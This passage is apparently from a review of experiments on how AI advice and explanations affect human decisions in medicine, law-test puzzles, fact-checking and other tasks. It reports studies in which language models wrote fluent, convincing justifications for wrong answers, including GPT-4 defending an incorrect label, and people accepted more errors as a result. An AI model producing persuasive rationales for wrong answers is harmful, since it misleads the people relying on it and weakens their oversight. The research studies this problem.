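*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

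Participants assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, they saw predictions from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the participants saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time.

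| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 76% | 77% |
| Biased model | 62% | 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no AI. Heatmaps reduced that loss by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

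The heatmaps did show signs of the problem. When the model was relying on a patient's age, for instance, they could highlight bone instead of lung. A clinician had to notice this, realize that bone has little to do with pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Few seem to have done so. Similarly, in the recruitment experiments by Cecil and colleagues, people saw bars that contradicted the advice but mostly didn't act on them.

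*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of AI explanation in an experiment with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One kind marked the important region of the X-ray, and the other showed similar images from past patients. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked region and 85.3% with similar images. When the AI was wrong, they were right only about a quarter of the time with either kind of explanation (23.6% with the marked region and 26.1% with similar images).

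AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar problem with mammograms. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps. They sometimes followed the AI when it was wrong. Six readers are too few to reliably estimate what the heatmaps added.

### Medical students and GPT-4

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. They had 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital each work through 15 real cases. For every case, the students gave probabilities for the possible diagnoses, read advice from the language model GPT-4, and then gave new probabilities. They earned more for more accurate probabilities. GPT-4 was right 73.4% of the time.

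GPT-4's advice was either a single diagnosis or probabilities for several, and each kind came with or without an explanation. Explanations raised participants' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues put the net benefit at 3.2 points, but their own figures imply less:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 = 1.9

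The first product is 3.2, so they appear to have counted the gain from correct advice without subtracting the loss from wrong advice. The corrected benefit is still positive, as it was for the persuasive explanation in the earlier worked example, because the AI was right more often than wrong.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to believe the AI was to change their probabilities as much as these students did. With explanations, this figure was 88% for correct advice and 79% for wrong advice. Students therefore gave somewhat more weight to correct advice, but they gave even wrong advice more weight than was justified for an AI with 73% accuracy.

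The AI's advice most influenced the students who were least sure of the diagnosis beforehand. With explained advice, their accuracy rose by 13.8 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.4 points when it was wrong, while the advice had little effect on confident students. Naming a single diagnosis swayed students more than giving probabilities did, but adding an explanation made even the probabilities too persuasive. Students also underestimated how much the explanations would influence them.

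As a remedy, Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. They calculate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them, but no group of students worked under such a rule. Doctors would also still see persuasive explanations for the errors the AI makes with high confidence.

### Skin diseases: the public and primary care physicians

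Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran similar experiments with lay people and doctors. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of the 12. Everyone answered both with and without its help, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The table shows by how many percentage points each display raised or lowered people's accuracy, which averaged about 70% without help.

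| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap added | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation added | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The four displays rank in the same order by size of effect in every column, but the effects are losses instead of gains when the AI is wrong. The display that helped most overall did the most harm in those cases. The difference between the heatmap and the prediction alone could be due to chance, but the extra harm from the written explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

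*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), an MIT article about the study, reports a researcher's remark that wrong advice hurt people more than right advice helped them. This can happen even if people don't find wrong advice more convincing, because someone who is right 70% of the time has 70 points to lose to wrong advice and only 30 to gain from right advice. If the photographs were equally hard in both cases, people who saw only the prediction adopted about 28% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 21% of the wrong advice. The written explanation made people more likely to follow both kinds of advice, raising those shares to about 44% and 30%.

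A language model wrote these explanations after the AI had made its prediction, and they gave reasons for that prediction even when it was wrong. In one example, the AI had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. The explanation cited the standard warning signs, including that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." A lay reader can confirm from the photograph that the mole is lopsided, but can't judge whether a harmless mole can be that lopsided too.

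The quality of the explanations mattered surprisingly little. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heatmaps and similar images was most noticeable among explanations they rated as poor.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They looked at photographs of many different skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians benefited from the AI whether it was right or wrong. Physicians improved most when they saw only the prediction and its confidence, and according to Zewe they improved least with written explanations.

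The physicians' apparent resistance, which Zewe describes as catching the AI's errors, is weak evidence that medical training protects people from wrong advice, because these physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, compared with about 70 points for the lay people. Xu and colleagues warn that the two experiments aren't directly comparable, and this difference is one reason why.

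The physicians' larger problem was following the AI too little. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. With its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, and the correct diagnosis was among their three in about 60%. So in roughly a quarter of cases, they listed the correct diagnosis but put something else first. They may often have hedged by adding the AI's suggestion below their own, which they couldn't do if they had to choose between melanoma and a harmless mole.

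### Brain scans: too little reliance

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) found that radiologists and other clinicians also relied too little on AI when checking head scans for bleeding inside the skull. Each of the 125 participants examined 50 scans in three separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and an annotation on the scan. Because the same people took part in all three arms, differences in skill between groups don't affect the comparison.

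*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a trial of annotated AI advice published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty participants were radiologists and 75 were less experienced, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice. They also improved diagnoses and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding.

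That figure can't show whether annotations help people catch errors, because it covers only correct advice. It also compares annotated advice with no advice, so it combines the effects of the prediction and the annotation. The benefit Gaube and colleagues describe is less under-reliance, not less over-reliance.

The finding that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance also depends on how often the AI was right. If an AI is right on 80% of 50 scans, it gives correct advice 40 times and wrong advice 10 times. Suppose a doctor rejects 15% of the correct advice and accepts half of the wrong advice. Under-reliance then leads to six wrong diagnoses and over-reliance to five, even though this doctor is poor at catching the AI's errors. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same habits would lead to four or five wrong diagnoses through under-reliance and ten through over-reliance.

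Under-reliance also occurs in tasks other than reading brain scans. *Calibrating Reliance* covers more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. Participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, which raised their accuracy by only two percentage points on average. Ignoring the AI was more common and more damaging than following it when it was wrong. As in other studies where people decide first, the procedure may have made participants more reluctant to change their answers.

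### Heart sounds: an AI that gets worse

In most experiments, the AI's accuracy stays the same throughout. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when the AI breaks down. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

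The researchers had told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, and gave them no feedback on their answers. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they listened. The other half classified each recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice.

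Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At first, they did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks they rejected some of its errors and did better than the AI, but worse than people without AI advice. All the advice in the last block was wrong, and participants followed it 42% of the time.

In the decide-first group, participants' accuracy before they saw the advice stayed stable across all four blocks, even with the mismatched pictures, so the recordings had not become harder. They had often written down the right answer and then changed it to agree with the AI.

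Deciding before seeing the AI's advice did not help. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues found that the difference between the groups changed significantly across the blocks (p = 0.037). But this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so a simple test of the last block alone gives a p-value of about 0.09. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that when their AI was wrong, people did worse if they saw its advice first.

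Only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system, the share rose to 37.5%. Participants' trust in the AI fell over the four blocks, but in the decide-first group, confidence in their own first answers fell before trust in the AI did.

This was a reasonable response, given what the researchers had told them. A doctor who is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time should expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements, if their errors are unrelated. A doctor who repeatedly disagrees with such an AI and never learns the correct answers has good reason to doubt their own hearing. Deciding first reveals people's disagreements with the AI without showing them who is right.

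No group in the experiment received explanations, but Schlicker and colleagues suggest that explanations or signs of uncertainty might help doctors notice a malfunction. The results give some reason to doubt this. Mismatched pictures were a visible sign of a fault in every recording of the last block, and most participants still didn't report that the system had changed.

### Why the results differ

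Expertise changes how much an explanation influences people. Khanna and colleagues found that explanations influenced uncertain students a lot and confident students very little, and He and colleagues found a benefit only for junior clinicians. According to Zewe, the people in the skin experiments who deferred most to the AI also did worst without it. People with less knowledge therefore gain more from explained advice when it is right and lose more when it is wrong. Experts may lose less because they rely on their own judgment, not because they use explanations to find errors. The physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues did best with no explanation. Experience didn't change the results for heart sounds, although 48 people are too few to rule out a difference.

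It also matters whether a doctor can check the explanation against the image. An annotation on a brain scan marks a particular spot as blood, and a trained reader can look there and agree or disagree. A heatmap shows only which regions influenced the model, not what the model detected there, so a doctor who sees the lungs highlighted learns very little about whether the patient has pneumonia.

Even a good annotation helps radiologists catch only some errors. If the AI wrongly reports bleeding, it has to mark a place where there is none, and a radiologist can see that. But if it misses a bleed and calls the scan normal, there is nothing to mark, so the radiologist has no explanation to check. Gaube and colleagues had to drop a normal chest X-ray from their analysis because it had no finding to annotate.

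Some written explanations also give doctors more to check than others. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several formats with radiologists who had help from a language model. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the model, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. One plausible reason is that radiologists can compare each step with the image, whereas a list only gives them more diagnoses to consider.

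Whether an explanation that mainly persuades looks like a success depends on the AI's error rate. The explanations in the study by Khanna and colleagues raise overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. The written explanations in the skin experiment raise it, compared with the prediction alone, if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The two AIs were right 73% and 83% of the time, well above those thresholds, and both studies found a net benefit.

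These thresholds assume that people would respond to explanations in the same way if the AI were less accurate. They might become more sceptical if they noticed the drop, but most of the participants who listened to heart sounds didn't report noticing when the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero. A hospital could therefore introduce persuasive explanations while its AI works well and see diagnoses improve, but if the AI later malfunctioned, the same explanations could lead doctors to accept more of its errors.

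## Experiments with explanations written by language models

In the experiment with photographs of moles, explanations written by a language model influenced lay people most. Heatmaps and bar charts are calculated from the model that made the prediction, but a language model can write a fluent argument for any answer.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) gives an example of GPT-4 defending a wrong label. One sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water. Another says only that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water. The second sentence follows from the first, but the researchers had GPT-4 argue for the label "neutral", which means that the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. GPT-4 wrote that the second sentence was "an accurate but not a comprehensive summary"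 because it left out the boys' clothes and the path. A reader in a hurry might not notice that these omissions have nothing to do with whether the second sentence follows from the first.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, how much sense it makes to people, from its faithfulness, how closely it reflects the way the model reached its answer. A SHAP chart is not perfectly faithful, but its bars and the model's average prediction have to add up to the score for the case. If an absurd reason counted heavily, it shows up as a long bar, whereas a written explanation can omit it. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) adds that a language model produces its recommendation and its rationale by the same process of generating likely text, so the rationale is not a record of how the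 model reached the recommendation.

An unfaithful explanation can still help people catch errors if they can check its claims, as Fok and Weld argued. Writing a faithful explanation as prose can also make it easier to read. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a language model turned SHAP values into short stories. People found the stories more convincing than SHAP charts in 93% of cases and understood the model much better, but this did not affect how often they agreed with it.

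### Confidence, accuracy and a revised claim

In the experiment where Cohen and colleagues had people answer three times, 27 master's students worked on visual puzzles, choosing which of eight panels completed a three-by-three grid of shapes. When they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% and their confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. The explanation then made them more confident (3.81) but not more accurate (48.8%).

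These figures combine written explanations with heatmaps, so they don't isolate the effect of the written explanations. In a separate analysis of 206 answers, Cohen and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The analysis included too few people to rule out that explanations help more, or less, when the AI is wrong. The students' initial confidence had a clearer effect. When the AI contradicted their answer, they adopted the AI's answer in 82% of cases if they were least confident and in 36% if they were most confident. The medical students who worked with GPT-4 showed a similar pattern.

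An answer can also make people overconfident without any explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and the AI's advice was always wrong. Access to the advice nearly doubled people's confidence. According to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, and accuracy from 27% to 9%. This is another reason to include a group that sees only the prediction in experiments.

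In their second experiment, Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. Everyone saw the same ten hard puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. Students working alone solved 24.6% of them, and those who saw only the AI's answer solved 53.5%. Students given a written explanation solved 57.0%, and those given the AI's probability for each candidate solved 60.5%.

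The two kinds of support differed more when the AI was wrong. Students corrected 16.2% of its errors when they saw a written explanation and 37.5% when they saw probabilities, which works out to 13 and 30 out of 80.

Cohen and colleagues first published these results as *The Persuasion Paradox*. The abstract said that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from model errors", and the paper reported a significant difference in recovery between the groups (p < 0.001). But it gave the same test statistic, 50.55, for both recovery and accuracy. Two different outcomes would hardly ever produce identical statistics, so one is probably a copying error.

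SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the researchers posted a revision titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* on 18 August. The revision no longer used the word "persuasion", and recovery no longer differed significantly across the four kinds of support (p = 0.055). The revised abstract concludes that "no single support strategy is universally effective."

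The original abstract also said that people's ratings of trust and clarity predicted their performance poorly. In this experiment, however, people were most accurate with the display they rated highest on both. The same was true in an experiment with law-school questions in the same paper.

The revised claim fits the evidence better. A p-value of 0.055 doesn't rule out a real difference, but the result depends on small groups and only four wrong answers, which may have been unusual. The probabilities also showed students which candidate the AI ranked second, which gave them an alternative if they doubted its first choice, whereas students who read an explanation had to solve the puzzle themselves. Some of the gap between 16.2% and 37.5% may therefore come from this hint rather than from the persuasive effect of prose.

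### More agreement, but little better judgment

If fluent prose misleads people because it is persuasive, more persuasive prose should mislead them more. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 online participants. Half judged whether people in the 1994 census had a high income, as in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, and half judged whether secondary school students would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and participants learned the correct answer after each case.

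Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but the increase was smaller with the extremely persuasive ones. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that the extremely persuasive explanations would produce the larger increase. Those explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. Giving a reason seems to have been enough to make people follow the AI more often.

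Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Without explanations, people followed correct predictions clearly more often than wrong ones, and explanations appeared to narrow that gap. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and each person saw only about six wrong predictions.

The unchanged accuracy also doesn't rule out that explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, following all its predictions five percentage points more often raises accuracy by only two points. With 80 people per kind of explanation and 20 cases per person, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 points or more, so it could have missed a gain that small.

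The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows this pattern more clearly. Its 240 participants looked at German advertisements and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts set the correct answers. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict based on the photographs and technical specifications, and its verdict was correct for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications. Half of all participants also saw written explanations.

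| | Overall verdict | Overall verdict, explained | Separate verdicts too | Separate verdicts too, all explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 68% | 72% | 72% | 77% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 44% | 40% | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy with both displays because people followed more of the correct advice. Averaged over the two displays, they followed 74.6% of it with explanations and 69.9% without, which raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. They also overrode slightly less of the wrong advice, which lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. The net gain just passes a one-sided significance test (p = 0.025).

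People who saw the most information were no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice than those who saw the least. Calculating d′ from how often people followed each kind of advice gives 0.31 for the simplest display and 0.38 for the fullest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with the fullest display, people were about eight percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

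The separate verdicts were meant to warn people when the photographs and the specifications led to different answers. Participants mostly ignored such conflicts, but followed the AI more when the verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both situations, so agreement did not make its answer more likely to be correct. Participants could not have known this, and their response was not unreasonable, because outside the experiment an answer that two sources support may well be more reliable.

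In a field experiment by Lane and colleagues, explanations had the most effect when evaluators had to use their own judgment. Seventy-two experts and 156 community volunteers decided which of 48 entries should advance in a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds socially useful projects. They worked without AI help, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with both the recommendations and a written rationale.

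Evaluators were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry with either form of AI help. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, which evaluators could compare with the facts. When the grounds were subjective, evaluators followed recommendations that came with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

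Later versions of the study examine the quality of the decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, which covers 3,002 decisions, reports that both groups with AI help outperformed people working alone, and that explanations did not improve decisions further. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. Both versions report that explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, but did not make their decisions better than those of people who saw only the recommendation.

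According to Wright, explanations also led evaluators to follow more of the AI's mistaken rejections, "substantially increasing false negatives" (good entries turned down). Wright gives no figure for the increase. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, adds that evaluators let fewer weak entries through. It reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 54% for people working alone. If these figures are right, the explanations mainly made evaluators more willing to reject entries, good or bad.

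In this study, a "good" entry is one that a panel of four experts would have advanced. Nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can make evaluators less likely to agree with the panel, which is somewhat different from making them miss a verifiable error.

Wright quotes the researchers' view that explanations work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Mouse-tracking data from the 2025 version fit this account. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on its recommendation were more likely to override it, particularly if the recommendation came with a rationale. But evaluators chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more because they were looking for reasons.

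### When written explanations help people reject errors

An experiment by Cohen and colleagues produced the most encouraging result. Eighty students each answered ten questions from the Law School Admission Test with help from an AI that answered six of them correctly. One group saw explanations written by a language model, and another saw explanations written by experts on the test.

| | Answer only | Probabilities | Expert's explanation | Language model's explanation |
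|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct answers | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Recovered from wrong answers | 27.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made the answers more persuasive, students would have corrected fewer wrong ones. These students were also more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%, but the experiment had no unaided group, so it can't establish complementary performance.

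The difference in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is weaker, because the groups had only 20 people each and the first version of the paper again printed the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy. Bansal and colleagues, who had about 100 people per group, found no significant benefit from explanations on similar questions.

Bansal and colleagues had matched the style of their arguments for wrong answers to that of their arguments for correct ones, a difference that could matter. When a language model defends a wrong answer to a logic question, its argument may contain a gap that an attentive reader can find. Cohen and colleagues suggest that format also matters, because students could compare a written argument directly with a written question but had to translate words into shapes for the visual puzzles. This fits the account that explanations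 help when they make an answer easier to verify.

It would also explain why probabilities were less useful here than in the puzzles. The language model often assigned a very high probability to its answer even when that answer was wrong. People couldn't detect those errors from the probability, but they might still have noticed that the model's argument was poor.

Contradictions in an explanation can also help people notice an error. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an earlier experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance on wrong answers specifically. People in the used-car experiment ignored a conflict between two verdicts, but a contradiction may be harder to overlook in a text they are already reading. Contradictions only help if language models contradict themselves more often when they are wrong, and a model that writes more coherently could contradict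 itself less without making fewer errors.

Another way to help is to give people the evidence behind an answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the language model listed its sources. Participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' reputation mattered more than their content. But a reputable source listed beside a wrong answer should make that answer more convincing, so much of the benefit may have come from the minority who opened the links.

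In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. The evidence was much easier to reach, because participants could open two evidence documents for each claim on the same screen. Everyone also saw how certain the AI was. One group saw no further explanation, another saw an argument for the verdict, and a third saw an account of what made the AI more or less certain, such as two passages that conflicted.

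| | No explanation | Argument for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People in all three groups were fairly good at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The gap between the first two rows is 37 to 39 percentage points, compared with roughly 8 to 13 points in the used-car experiment. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and the fact-checking experiment can't show how much the evidence contributed because every participant had access to it. Participants could also reject a verdict by choosing to "do more research", which is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

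Explanations made people less likely to read all the evidence, as the substitution account predicts. But they had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts (p = 0.164), and the effect did not depend on whether those verdicts were right. Many participants seem to have used the explanation as a summary and opened a document when something looked doubtful. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

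In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an argument for the verdict used wrong verdicts about four percentage points more often than people who saw no explanation. The rough 95% interval runs from four points less often to 12 points more often, so the experiment could have missed considerable harm. It therefore only partly supports their conclusion that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence. Showing people reasons for uncertainty did not clearly improve their judgment, since they used slightly fewer wrong verdicts but also slightly fewer correct ones.

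The convenience of the evidence probably mattered a great deal. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own study, 205 of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Some people in a pilot study had focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit per claim and asked participants whether they would use the AI's verdict, rather than whether the claim was true. They also told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable, whereas people checking a chatbot's sources at work would have to judge reliability for themselves.

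## Experiments that change how people use the advice

In most of the experiments so far, an explanation appeared next to the AI's answer, and people could read it or ignore it. Other researchers have kept the explanation the same and changed the procedure, by making people think before accepting advice, having them decide in groups, or keeping the person's judgment separate from the AI's.

### Making people think first

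Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt doctors before they settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. The 199 Mechanical Turk participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

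In two of the designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Three others added forcing, which meant people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. In another, people had no AI. Nobody saw the suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment shows what forcing adds to advice that comes with an explanation, but not what the explanation itself adds.

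The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates, so people could catch the error by noticing, for instance, that the rice on the plate was missing from the list. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forcing |
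|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong and people saw its advice straight away, they were 41 percentage points less accurate than people who had no AI. Forcing reduced that gap by 19 points, to 22. But people also seem to have followed correct advice less often with forcing, which lowered their accuracy by about five points on meals where the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this loss cancelled most of the gain, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

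Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that forcing reduces reliance on correct predictions, and they explain its effect in terms of effort. Following the AI normally takes the least effort, but a person who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves little time by not thinking. That is a long wait, though, for a study that included 26 meals and took participants about 15 minutes on average.

People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing was more helpful for people who enjoy demanding thinking, but the evidence for this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The gains in finding the ingredient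 alone were almost equal (8% to 29%, and 9% to 26%).

Later tests have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations forced people to work out the rest themselves, but worked less well than full ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would be violent. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into those judgments. Forcing, like explanations, may help only when people can check the answer, as they could with the photographs of meals.

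### Seeing a risk score before or after deciding

The simplest kind of forcing is to make people answer before they see the advice. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested this with 531 Mechanical Turk workers, using cases of real offenders from Pennsylvania. Participants first judged 14 offenders without the model and learned after each one whether the person had been rearrested within three years. They then judged 25 more with the model's risk estimate, but without explanations or feedback. About half saw the estimate straight away, and the others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing it.

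Both groups had nearly the same accuracy, 57.6% for those who answered first and 57.4% for the others, and both disagreed with the model in 34.6% of cases. The model was right about two-thirds of the time. These figures imply that people in either group agreed with about 67% of its correct predictions and overrode about 38% of its wrong ones. If they had followed every prediction, they would have been eight or nine percentage points more accurate. Answering twice took about 15 minutes for the whole set, compared with 11 for the other group.

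In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the model's risk estimate ended up an average of 13.3 percentage points away from it, compared with 16.1 for those who saw it immediately. The researchers had expected the reverse, because seeing the estimate first could anchor people to it. The result may help explain why Green and Chen found that answering first slightly improved forecasts. Their scoring rewarded small movements towards a better estimate, which often leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged.

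People who answered first changed only about 10% of their yes-or-no answers, though they believed they had changed 34%. Some of their disagreements with the model also had little to do with how they judged the risk. When participants themselves put the risk of rearrest between 40% and 49%, they predicted a rearrest 44% of the time. Someone can therefore accept the model's estimate and still appear to override it. This was probably more common because the screen showed the model's percentage but not the prediction it implied.

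In predictions about these offenders, answering first took extra time and did not help people catch errors. It also did not help the doctors who listened to heart sounds with a failing AI.

### Telling people where the AI is weak

People could also learn in advance which kinds of cases an AI gets wrong. Unlike an explanation of a single prediction, this gives them a reason to doubt some predictions and not others. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which an AI helped people control a changing system. Instructions about one specific weakness of the AI improved their joint performance. We would expect this if people knew when to take over, but it doesn't by itself show that they rejected more wrong advice.

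Instructions that warn people about an AI's weakness take little time, but someone has to know the weakness first, as the designers of the house-price experiments did. A hospital can't give such a warning if its AI has started to fail for an unknown reason.

More general warnings have had less consistent effects. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified cases with a biased AI. People followed fewer wrong recommendations when they were told the AI's error rate in the first experiment, and when they were warned that it could make mistakes in the second. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while they had the AI's help, but they copied its bias less when they later worked alone. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, in which people judged whether two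 photographs showed the same face, found no advantage in revealing the AI's accuracy. When people were also shown how similar the AI judged the faces to be, they relied on it more but were no better at detecting wrong advice.

A general warning gives people the same reason to doubt every prediction. It can reduce over-reliance by making them more sceptical, but they still have to work out which predictions are wrong.

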